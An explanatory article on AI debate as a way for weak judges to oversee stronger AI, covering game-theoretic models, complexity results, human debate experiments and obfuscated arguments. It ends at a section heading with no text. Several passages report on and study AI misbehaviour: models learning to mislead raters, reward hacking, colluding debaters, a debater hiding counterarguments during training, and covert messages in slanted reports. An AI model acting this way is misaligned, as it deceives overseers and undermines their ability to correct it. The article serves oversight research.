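# Testing AI debate protocols with game theory and human experiments

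## What AI debate is and what an evaluation has to show

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to give true answers to questions that people cannot settle unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question, a judge who knows less than either of them reads the argument and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when language models were still too weak to try it. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways for a weaker supervisor to reliably supervise a stronger AI system.

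### Where human judgment runs out

Developers train most AI assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgments, and developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. None of these steps measures whether the answers are true. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training teaches a model to sound truthful but does not ensure that it is truthful.

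*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives several reasons why raters fail. People have biases, and a direct question tends to draw a quick, intuitive reply. Raters may also lack the knowledge a question requires. For example, judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice takes knowledge of both medicine and law. And some questions, such as how to design the best transit system for a city, need more thought than a person can give them in the time available. Irving and Askell still think such questions have right answers, roughly the ones a person would give if someone pointed out their biases and they had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think.

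There is some evidence of the damage, but its quality is mixed. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped the preferences that people had just expressed between pieces of text, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. In a separate test, Wu corrupted half of the preference data behind a reward model. Picking the answers that this model scored highest then worked no better than picking at random, although the scores kept rising. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of answers with a perfect rating rose to more than 80%, but misleading language also increased. On questions about politics, weasel words became about 9.8% more common and empty rhetoric about 6.1%.

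*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people without making them better at the task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found two faults in the reading-comprehension experiment. The reward model never saw the story that the questions were about, and the model in training saw so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they fixed these faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one setting, without human raters, and they do not doubt that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. It remains uncertain how strongly ordinary training leads models to act on that incentive.

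Replacing the human rater with an AI model does not remove the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The share of correct answers rose at first, then fell while the rewards kept rising.

### The game, move by move

In the simplest version of the 2018 game, two debaters receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. If Alice wins with probability *p*, Bob wins with probability 1 − *p*, and each tries to raise their own chance of winning.

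Suppose a driver collects a car from the garage and finds a new alternator, the part that charges the battery, on the bill. The driver doesn't know whether the car needed one. Two advisers who understand cars look over the paperwork. Alice says the bill is fair, but Bob says the driver should refuse to pay for the alternator. Alice points to a test sheet showing that the battery was not charging. Bob replies that a slack belt gives the same reading, and that the garage fitted a new belt the same day. Most drivers would now side with Bob. But Alice answers that the mechanic fitted the belt first and then tested again, and the reading was still low. The driver can check this by comparing the times printed on two pieces of paper.

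The advisers followed one line of dispute down to something the driver could verify, without going through the whole bill, and Irving and colleagues want debates to work the same way. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints too big to show anyone, and a debate traces a single path through it. That path is good evidence about the rest of the tree only if the debaters are skilled. A skilled Bob who wants to win attacks where he thinks Alice is weakest, so if she survives there, she would probably have survived elsewhere. Unlike in school debating, where speakers lose marks for leaving a point unanswered, a debater here needs to refute only one of the opponent's arguments to win. A debater who drops an argument to start another has conceded.

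Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues (2018) call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The intuition is that a lie has to fit every fact the opponent might raise, whereas the opponent needs only one fact that it does not fit. If Alice had invented the second test, Bob could ask to see the sheet, and she would have to invent a reason it was missing. But some lies might be easier to tell than to refute, because the refutation is long, technical or unwelcome to the judge. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds is an empirical question and that the answer may differ between settings. Their own experiment on it was a toy game with images of handwritten digits.

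The debaters are opponents so that each has a reason to expose the other's lies. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both behave honestly, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward beforehand. Without one, two debaters with a shared interest could settle on consistent lies. Making them opponents does not force either one to lie. In the 2018 game, Bob may look at the bill, agree that it is fair, and compete with Alice only over who explains it better.

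Later work often changes this part. Michael and colleagues assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues gave the debaters fixed roles, a proposer who answers and a critic who attacks the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about that experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may say false things, as long as the proposer's opening answer is true. This aim is weaker than the 2018 hope that both debaters would end up telling the truth, and probably easier to reach. When someone reports that honesty won, it is therefore worth checking which debater's honesty they mean.

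The garage bill also illustrates the other terms used in the research. The driver is the *judge*, the person or weaker model whose verdict determines the rewards. In *consultancy*, the comparison protocol that Michael and colleagues introduced, the driver has one adviser and no opponent to check what that adviser says. A coin toss decides which answer the adviser must defend, so half the time the adviser argues for the wrong one. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, where a person also deals with a single expert whom they cannot check. In *self-play*, one model argues both for and against the bill, over many thousands of bills, so each side always meets an opponent of its own strength. In an *equilibrium*, neither adviser could win more often by changing only their own way of arguing.

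Advisers need not be honest in equilibrium. If drivers always side with whichever adviser names the lower price, both advisers will learn to name low prices, and neither will gain by stopping.

### Debate as a training method

Debate is proposed as a way to train models, so users would not need to watch two chatbots dispute each answer. Copies of a model debate a large number of questions, and reinforcement learning makes the winning moves more likely. After training, according to Irving and colleagues, the system can stop after the second step of the game and simply state its answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise keep only the proposer's first response. In the garage example, the driver would get a plain verdict from one adviser, trained in debates where an opponent could challenge its verdicts.

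There would be too many training debates for people to read most of them. The 2018 plan was to have people judge a sample and train a model to predict their verdicts on the rest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use existing AI models as judges, with people writing the rules of the debate and auditing the results. Under either approach, a test finding about human judges applies to training only to the extent that the AI judges decide as people do.

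Some researchers would keep the debates running at deployment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer could argue that a debate-trained research system is safe to use inside an AI company. Under this proposal, the developer continues to have the system's answers and actions debated and to retrain on the verdicts, because a model that was honest in training may meet new kinds of question or behave differently once training ends. Debate at deployment is less promising as a way to control models that are already untrustworthy. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that the two sides could collude to fool the judge. The verdict is informative only if both sides are trying to win.

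Debate is meant for training models, so showing that it helps a judge pick the right answer is only part of the evidence. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiments, said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that studies up to then had mostly shown supervisors becoming more accurate, while the goal was to train models that are more accurate themselves.

### Three claims that need separate tests

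The hope behind debate rests on claims about training, the rules and the judges. Buhl and colleagues divide their argument in much the same way. It requires that training has come close to an equilibrium of the game, that the system makes few mistakes at any such equilibrium, and that the human input rewards correct answers reliably enough.

The claim about the rules is mathematical. It says that honest play wins, given a precise protocol and a judge who follows it. Theorists call such a protocol "provably correct", and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes it as rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the human judge should weigh their arguments. The 2018 paper used complexity theory to argue for a claim of this kind, assuming a judge of limited computing power who never errs and debaters of unlimited computing power. A proof can establish the claim for the idealised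 players it describes, and a counterexample can refute it. One serious candidate for a counterexample is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. Under the classic rules, a debater who cannot find the flaw loses, so a liar could win even if the judge is careful and the training is flawless.

Whether people judge debates well enough is a question for social science that no theorem can answer. Irving and Askell suspect there is a threshold for how good a judge must be. Debate would help a biased judge who is willing to change their mind when an opponent exposes the bias, but it would hurt one who welcomes arguments that confirm the bias, because the debaters would learn to make them. They offer this as intuition, but researchers can test it before any AI system is good enough to debate, by having people play the debaters.

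In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, explains that a sound protocol could fail if debaters steer the argument towards questions on which the judge makes systematic errors. Whether debate helps may also depend on who is judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most of the AI models tested as judges showed no reliable gain from the same kind of debate. A good result with human judges therefore doesn't justify automating the judging, and 57.6% accuracy is still far too low for a dependable training signal.

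The remaining claim, about training, is that reinforcement learning produces the play that the mathematics assumes. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports that Irving compared debate with the self-play used to master chess and Go, but the 2018 paper concedes that no theory guarantees a stable result. It describes a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and, with no lies to catch, lose the habit of catching them. One debater then starts lying again and wins for a while.

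*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory that the existence of a winning strategy does not guarantee that debaters can learn it. In the paper's model, debaters do not know in advance how the judge decides and have to learn it from the verdicts. An honest winning strategy exists in every case the paper considers, but in some cases debaters who oppose each other can never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. These are constructed examples, so we cannot infer from them how often such cases would arise in training.

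Kenton and colleagues found a more ordinary failure in real training. When they set no limit on the length of the critic's replies, the critic wrote more and more, persuaded the judge to reject almost everything, and training broke down. The rules had looked sensible beforehand, and only a training run could reveal this problem. With a limit of up to 150 words, debate did better than training without a critic.

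Success on all three would still not show that a model is aligned. Michael argues in the talk that a truthful model is not as good as an aligned one, even if we could ask it what we ought to do. The person overseeing the training sees the user's instruction, which may not match what the user wanted, and users are often wrong about what they want.

Proofs, human experiments and training curves also leave out what happens inside the debaters. They cover only what the debaters write, how the judge rules and what reward follows. A model that training has shaped to answer honestly could produce the same transcripts as one that answers honestly only while it expects to be graded. Buhl and colleagues worry in particular about a debater that holds back good counterarguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Their safety argument depends on a guarantee that this is not happening.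 They do not know how to get one, but one of the routes they suggest is interpretability, research that tries to read what a model computes from its internal activations and weights.

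## Writing the protocol as a game and finding its equilibria

Researchers can work out whether the rules of a debate favour honesty before they train a model or recruit a judge. To do so, they have to write the protocol as a game, precisely enough that the record of a debate determines who won. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) provides a template that separates what a designer has to accept from what a designer can choose.

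The designer can't change the environment. It consists of the possible states of the world and their probabilities, the questions and answers, a measure of how far each answer is from the truth, and a set of "experiments", which are checks that give the judge direct information about the world. The designer chooses the rest: which answers are allowed, what language the debaters use, which statements are legal at each point, when the debate stops, which experiment the judge runs, and how the rewards depend on all this.

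The game is similar to the 2018 one, except that both debaters see the state of the world, which is hidden from the judge, and choose their answers simultaneously. After the arguments, the judge runs one experiment, and the rules convert the transcript and the experiment's result into zero-sum payoffs. The outcome is the answer given by the debater with the higher payoff, and the debate error is the distance between that answer and the truth.

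The judge in this game is a fixed function from transcripts to verdicts. It is not a player, because players have goals and can change their strategy. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) defines a protocol in much the same way, as two sets of strategies and a verifier that turns the messages into one debater's payoff, a number between −1 and 1. With language models, the strategy sets might contain every model of a given size, and the verifier might be a set of prompts. Rewording a judge's prompt therefore creates a new game, and a proof about the old one may no longer apply.

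### A claim with eight parts

Suppose the garage bill lists eight charges and is correct only if every charge is correct. The driver has time to check only one.

| Part of the game | In the debate about the bill |
|---|---|
| Players | Alice, who answers, and Bob, who challenges her |
| What they see | Both know which charges are right. The driver does not. |
| Moves | Alice calls the whole bill right or wrong, then does the same for charges 1–4 and for charges 5–8. Bob opens one of these halves. They repeat this with the half he opened, then with a pair, until a single charge is left. |
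| Limit on the moves | Alice's labels must fit together: a group is right exactly when both its halves are. |
| Judge | The driver checks the last charge and compares it with Alice's label. |
| Payoffs | If the label is true, Alice gets +1 and Bob −1. If it is false, the payoffs are reversed. |

You can solve such a game by working backwards from the last choice. Suppose only charge 6 is wrong and Alice calls the bill right, so all her labels must be "right". If Bob reaches the pair 5–6, he opens charge 6 and Alice gets −1. The pair 7–8 has no false label and would give her +1. Bob therefore prefers 5–6, so the half 5–8 is worth −1 to Alice. The half 1–4 is worth +1 to her, so Bob opens 5–8 first, and Alice loses if she calls the bill right.

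If she had said the bill was wrong and labelled every part truthfully, she would have won whichever part Bob opened. Bob can also beat the opposite lie. If all eight charges are right and Alice says the bill is wrong, she has to label at least one half wrong, and Bob can follow that false label down to a single charge. The true answer therefore earns Alice +1 in every world and a false one earns her −1 against a competent Bob, so she tells the truth in every equilibrium.

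A driver who picked a charge at random would find the wrong one only one time in eight. The whole gain comes from Bob knowing which charge is wrong, and it disappears if he lacks the computing power to find it.

Against an honest Alice, Bob scores −1 whichever branch he opens, so he loses nothing by always opening the left-hand one without looking. An honest Alice and a careless Bob are in equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing alone. The rules reward Alice for honesty but give Bob no reason to stay vigilant once she is honest, and this could start the training cycle that Irving and colleagues describe.

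### Changing one rule

In a variant of the game, Alice opens the final charge instead of Bob. If charge 6 is wrong, she can call the bill right, and when Bob steers to the pair 5–6, she opens charge 5. Her label for that charge is true, so she wins. She would also have won by telling the truth, so she now gets the same reward for either answer. She can get a faulty bill accepted as right whenever it has at most one wrong charge in each pair, which covers 80 of the 255 possible faulty bills. She can also get a correct bill judged wrong by calling one charge wrong and opening its neighbour.

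If a coin instead decides whether Alice must call the bill right or wrong, she loses half the time against a good Bob, and both can expect a payoff of zero. Finding out the truth no longer helps her choose an answer, but she benefits from learning to place a false label where Bob is least likely to look. Bob now meets a lie in half his games, so he has a reason to keep searching.

This makes assigned sides better for measuring a protocol than for training with it. Irving and colleagues assign sides in their experiments, partly because human debaters may be inclined to tell the truth anyway. If the honest side beats every liar, a debater free to choose would do best by being honest. For training, they prefer to let debaters choose their sides, so that no debater earns a reward specifically for deceiving the judge.

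Their experiment with handwritten digits shows how much such details can matter. Two programs saw a digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge program, one arguing for the true digit and the other against it. When the judge saw six random pixels instead, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The honest debater won 88.9% of games when the liar had to commit to one false digit beforehand, and 74.4% when any wrong verdict counted as a win for the liar. Under the second rule, the honest debater won 81.5% of games when the liar went first, but only 67.4% when the honest debater did. To offset the advantage of moving second, Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous moves, a pair of debates with the order swapped, or a handicap like the extra points that the second player gets in Go.

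### Debates that can only reveal facts

Kovařík and Carey use a simplified game, the feature debate, to study when truth wins. The world is a long list of features, and each argument reveals the value of one. Debaters cannot lie about a feature, on the assumption that the opponent would point out the lie and the judge could check it. Each debater makes *N* arguments. The judge knows the probability of each world, updates correctly on every fact revealed and ends with an estimate *f̂* of the answer. If the debaters answered *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first scores |*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|, so a debater gains by being closer to the judge's final estimate than the opponent is. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium gives the right answer in every possible world.

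Debate about the bill works badly under these rules. Suppose all eight charges are right, though each had an even chance of being wrong, and each debater may reveal three facts. The honest debater reveals three correct charges, and the other reveals irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the car. Five charges remain unknown, so the judge puts the chance that the bill is right at 1 in 32, and both debaters do best by giving that as their answer. In the earlier game, a single check settled the same bill because Alice had committed to a general claim that Bob could attack anywhere. Kovařík and Carey think such commitments are probably critical to the success of debate, and list their absence as a limitation of the toy model.

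They call a question like this unfair because one side needs far more argument than the other. Debates can also be unstable. Suppose the question is whether the number of wrong charges is odd. Each new fact can reverse the answer, so a judge who thinks errors are rare will be confident after every argument and change sides after the next. A debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The opponent has to spend a turn explaining the solution, or several turns if it involves several facts, and the judge may run out of patience before the explanation is finished.

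A feature debate promotes truth if the answer depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as possible. Guarantees for shorter debates need extra assumptions. If the *i*-th feature accounts for at most a 1/2^*i* share of the variation in the answer, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, the error is at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where *L* is roughly the largest difference between possible answers. With 25 arguments per debater, this bound is about 3% of *L*.

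When the evidence is independent, each fact shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, so both debaters present their strongest facts and the order doesn't matter. The judge can still be wrong if two strong facts support the false answer and many weak ones support the true one, because the debate may be too short to present all the weak ones.

When the debaters play optimally but give different answers, whoever argues second gains, on average, the distance between the answers. Choosing the order by coin toss makes the game fair to the debaters but leaves the judge just as misinformed. Kovařík and Carey therefore recommend measuring how much the payoffs change when the debaters swap order. A large change suggests that the debate is far from promoting truth, but a small change is weaker evidence that it does promote truth, because order makes no difference in the eight-charge example and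 the judge still ends up almost completely wrong.

### What economists learned about competing advocates

The judge in a feature debate doesn't consider why a debater chose to reveal each fact, but economists have studied judges who do. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, using a model in which the parties give verifiable information to a decision-maker.

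They found that a decision-maker who is strategically sophisticated and well informed, including about what the parties want, may not need competition. For example, a buyer who treats every silence as bad news can learn a lot from a single seller. Competition is generally not enough if the decision-maker is naive or badly informed, but sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the condition for full revelation in this model: whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. Two debaters defending opposite answers seem to meet this condition, which is encouraging for debate with an inexpert judge. Debate can still fail, though, as it did in the feature debate about the bill, where one party wanted the truth known but had too few turns to reveal it.

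In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) focus on debates with limited time. Five aspects of a question each favour one of two outcomes, and the right outcome is the one that most of them favour. Both debaters know all five aspects, the listener knows none, and there is time for only two arguments in total. Debaters may reveal only aspects that truly support their own side. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the judging rule that gives the wrong verdict in the fewest of the 32 possible combinations.

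| Procedure | When debater 1 wins, under a best rule | Mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker, two arguments | Both arguments come from aspects 1–3, or they are aspects 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Simultaneous, one argument each | Debater 2's aspect is not next to debater 1's, with the five arranged in a circle | 5 |
| Sequential, one argument each | Debater 2 has no accepted reply. Only 2 answers 1; 3 or 5 answers 2; only 4 answers 3; 2 or 5 answers 4; 1 or 4 answers 5 | 3 |

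The count of five for simultaneous debate is an average, because in ten of the combinations the best play by both sides amounts to a coin toss. Adding an opponent to a single speaker helps here only if the opponent can respond to what the speaker said, and it then prevents one mistake in 32.

The rules in the table work by letting the listener learn from what a speaker fails to say. A listener who accepts any two arguments from a single speaker makes ten mistakes, while one who insists on particular pairs can infer something when the speaker doesn't produce them. In the sequential debate, the listener likewise draws conclusions from a reply that debater 2 did not give. But it is hard to imagine a jury following that list of accepted replies. Glazer and Rubinstein illustrate the five aspects with five cities and ask what happens if the rule may refer only to whether a city is in the Far East.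 The best sequential debate then leads to seven mistakes, while a single speaker judged under the same restriction still leads to only four. So when the ideal rules for a debate are too complicated for the judge, the debate can produce more mistakes than hearing one speaker alone.

They also mention a procedure that makes no mistakes, but set it aside because it allows a different kind of move. Debater 1 names three aspects as favourable, and debater 2 wins only by showing that one of them is not. The listener hears one claim and checks at most one fact. The same method of commitment and challenge worked for the bill.

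### How far the argument scales

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to ask how hard a question such a debate could settle. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists usually treat this as a rough definition of a feasible computation. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on running time. It includes problems that may take an astronomical number of steps, such as perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

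The argument replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and adds moves one at a time. With no debaters, the judge can answer only what it can compute. With one debater to supply a solution, it can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check, such as whether a sudoku can be completed. If Bob may reply, Alice can win exactly when there is a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, the judge accepts. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". By a standard theorem, conditions of this form can express every problem in PSPACE if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question. So every PSPACE problem has a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the right answer.

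One example is counting the primes among the more than 10³⁰ numbers that can be written with up to 100 binary digits. Alice states how many primes there are in the whole range and how many are in its lower half. The difference is her count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. They divide that half in the same way, and after about a hundred divisions a single number is left. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

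The proof needs debaters with unlimited computing power because Alice has to know the counts and Bob has to recognise the false one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out that identifying the flawed part of a problem can be much harder than dividing the problem into parts, which matters when computing power is limited. The proof also assumes a judge that never errs, and since the verdict may depend on a single check, one error can let a dishonest debater win. Finally, the theorem lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, which isn't possible with a human judge.

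The halving method is also limited when the question concerns a random process. Alice could choose the random events so that each step of a simulation looked plausible but the final outcome was extremely improbable, and Bob could not point to any single false step. Irving and colleagues present the whole result as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The result does show that, in principle, a weak judge need not limit debate to easy questions.

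### How strong a guarantee is

Theorists prove that a protocol is complete, meaning that a debater can successfully defend a true claim, and sound, meaning that the opponent can defeat a false one. How reassuring these proofs are depends on what they assume about the other player.

The equilibria discussed so far are Nash equilibria. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that in a zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff is the same in every Nash equilibrium. So if a debate has both an honest and a dishonest equilibrium, the rewards give the debaters no reason to prefer the honest one, as happened when Alice opened the last charge. An algorithm can find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of a table listing every strategy. No one could write down that table for debates in ordinary language, so developers have to rely on training to approximate an equilibrium.

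In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees it before responding. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) explains that in two-player zero-sum games this leads to the same strategies as a Nash equilibrium if the leader can randomise. The strategies can differ if the leader has to commit to a definite move. In rock-paper-scissors, a follower who sees the leader's move can always win, but no single move beats all three. A proof that Bob can defeat every dishonest Alice may likewise need a different Bob for each Alice. The guarantee Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove takes this form, because they build Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which is possible only once her strategy is fixed.

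A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does. Honesty is dominant in the original game about the bill. Truthful labels win against any Bob, and a Bob who opens a false label whenever he sees one beats any Alice who lies. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a protocol in which honesty is dominant on each individual question, whereas the guarantee of Brown-Cohen and colleagues against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions. The paper argues that training towards dominant strategies is much more stable in practice. This is plausible because neither debater has to keep adapting to the other, but the paper contains no training experiment to support it.

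Even this guarantee leaves debaters some freedom, because there may be many honest ways to win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) models a debater who wants to win and also to influence what the judge believes about something else. In the protocol it analyses, the debater reports a series of probabilities, and the rules tolerate small inaccuracies. The debater can shade each report slightly to pass on information about an unrelated matter with little risk of losing, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a consistent slant across several rounds. This limits such shading but doesn't eliminate it, and it gives the judge more work.

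## Checking that an honest debater with limited computing power can win

Bob loses his advantage in the garage bill game if he knows there is a mistake but not where it is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a liar can cause this with an obfuscated argument. The problem came up when people debated physics questions under rules that OpenAI researchers had been fixing for months.

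### How people debated at OpenAI

In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe using people as stand-ins for highly capable AI systems. In late 2019, they had two debaters who understood a question argue before a judge who didn't. One debater defended the right answer and stayed honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer.

At first the debaters took turns writing free-text messages of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with workers' accuracy when they had no help and when they had read one explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. Even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer.

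The team then gave up on statistical comparisons and instead aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The team reasoned that if honesty has a systematic advantage, a few debates should be enough to see it. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Later, to get judges who were attentive but not experts, the team accepted only people who answered all five questions of a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

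In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points. Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules. In each round, each debater made an argument of two to four claims, with 250 characters in total, and then objected to the other's claims. The next round covered one disputed objection, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last round. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

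Short claims turned out to be ambiguous, and the dishonest debater could exploit this. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" may mean the ice alone, or the ice and the air together. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has escaped, but the water would spill only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't. The dishonest debater switched between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument the honest debater attacked, and the honest debater had too few characters to explain the trick to a layperson.

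The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent, taken at the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't tailor its answer accordingly. If it always gives the claim the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that fails under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team approximated this by letting debaters go back and replay a round, or by putting the question to a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that claim.

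In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. But this result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Cross-examination forces a liar to commit to one argument, which helps only if the opponent can find the flaw in it.

### A hundred steps and one flaw

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 100 steps. The conclusion needs every step, but exactly one is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. Bob has good independent reasons to think the answer is false, but under the OpenAI rules he has to say where the flaw is. If he picks a step at random, Alice wins 99 debates out of 100.

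The judge could instead side with Bob whenever he insists that there must be a flaw somewhere. Then a dishonest Bob could defeat every long argument, including the true ones. The judge can hardly tell a true argument from Alice's false one by checking a step, because every step is right in the true argument and 99 out of 100 are right in hers. A judge who checked one randomly chosen step in each of 100 separate debates would still have a 37% chance of never finding the flaw.

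Such arguments are easy to make. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic, which works roughly as follows. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks some statement B that nobody in the debate can evaluate, and supports F with two claims:

- B implies F.
- If B implies F, then F is true.

Together these prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false: the first if B is true, the second if B is false. Alice then supports each of the two claims in the same way, using new statements that nobody can evaluate. A true claim always splits into two true ones, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. After seven rounds she has 128 claims, exactly one of which is false, and Bob can't find it without knowing whether her new statements are true. In ordinary language, the equivalent is to keep choosing sub-claims that are relevant, sound like something an honest debater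 would say, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying. This is worrying, but the evidence is fairly thin. The questions came from one field, and according to a reply in the discussion under their post, they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

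Bob's obvious defence is to argue that Alice's whole argument is of a suspicious kind. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, is prime. Alice says it is, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Bob can prove that the number is not prime without finding a factor, but he can't say which of her two claims is false. He can still explain to the judge that finding factors is extremely hard, so his failure to find one is no evidence for Alice. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't expect this example to fool anyone. The defence is weaker in physics, because an expert's suspicion may rest on having solved many similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into an argument for a layperson.

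Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for comparison, one argument tree had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The debaters hardly disagreed at the ends of its branches, where the largest gap was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater there, a judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which is probably too much to ask.

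They conclude that debate can be trusted only where a random search would find a flaw. Such a search works if the argument is short, or if it is robust, meaning that the conclusion fails only when many steps fail. If 20 of the 100 steps had to be wrong before the conclusion failed, a random challenge would find a bad step 20% of the time, and five challenges would find at least one about two times in three.

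### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out every step in a form that a person could check. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the problem takes, and that the judge needs much less. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post about the paper, describes the simplest version, in which Alice writes out her full reasoning, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks that step with at most one human query (a question to a person).

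Bob can find a false step by going through the record himself, because he can predict what a person would say about each step. In the 100-step case, he does 100 checks and the human judge does one. If Alice lies, she must write down a false step where Bob can see it, however much computing power she has.

This version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. They don't, so the main protocol works with probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher's plan says to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgment. At each step of such a plan, the debate goes like this:

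1. Alice states the probability that a person would answer "yes", given the earlier steps. She might say that there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study.
2. The debaters draw the answer at random. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, and the answer is "yes" if the result is no larger than Alice's probability.
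3. Bob either lets the debate go on or stops it and disputes Alice's probability.
4. If Bob stops the debate, the judge puts this one question to many people. Alice loses if the share who say "yes" is too far from her figure, and wins otherwise.

If Bob never stops the debate, the answer drawn at the last step is the verdict.

The shared random number stops Alice from choosing the random events herself, as she could in the halving method. The sum of the two debaters' numbers is uniformly random as long as one of them draws honestly. Each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a number, as in cross-examination, so neither can pick a number to suit the situation.

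Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater then wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent. A developer who needs more certainty can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict.

### What the stability condition costs

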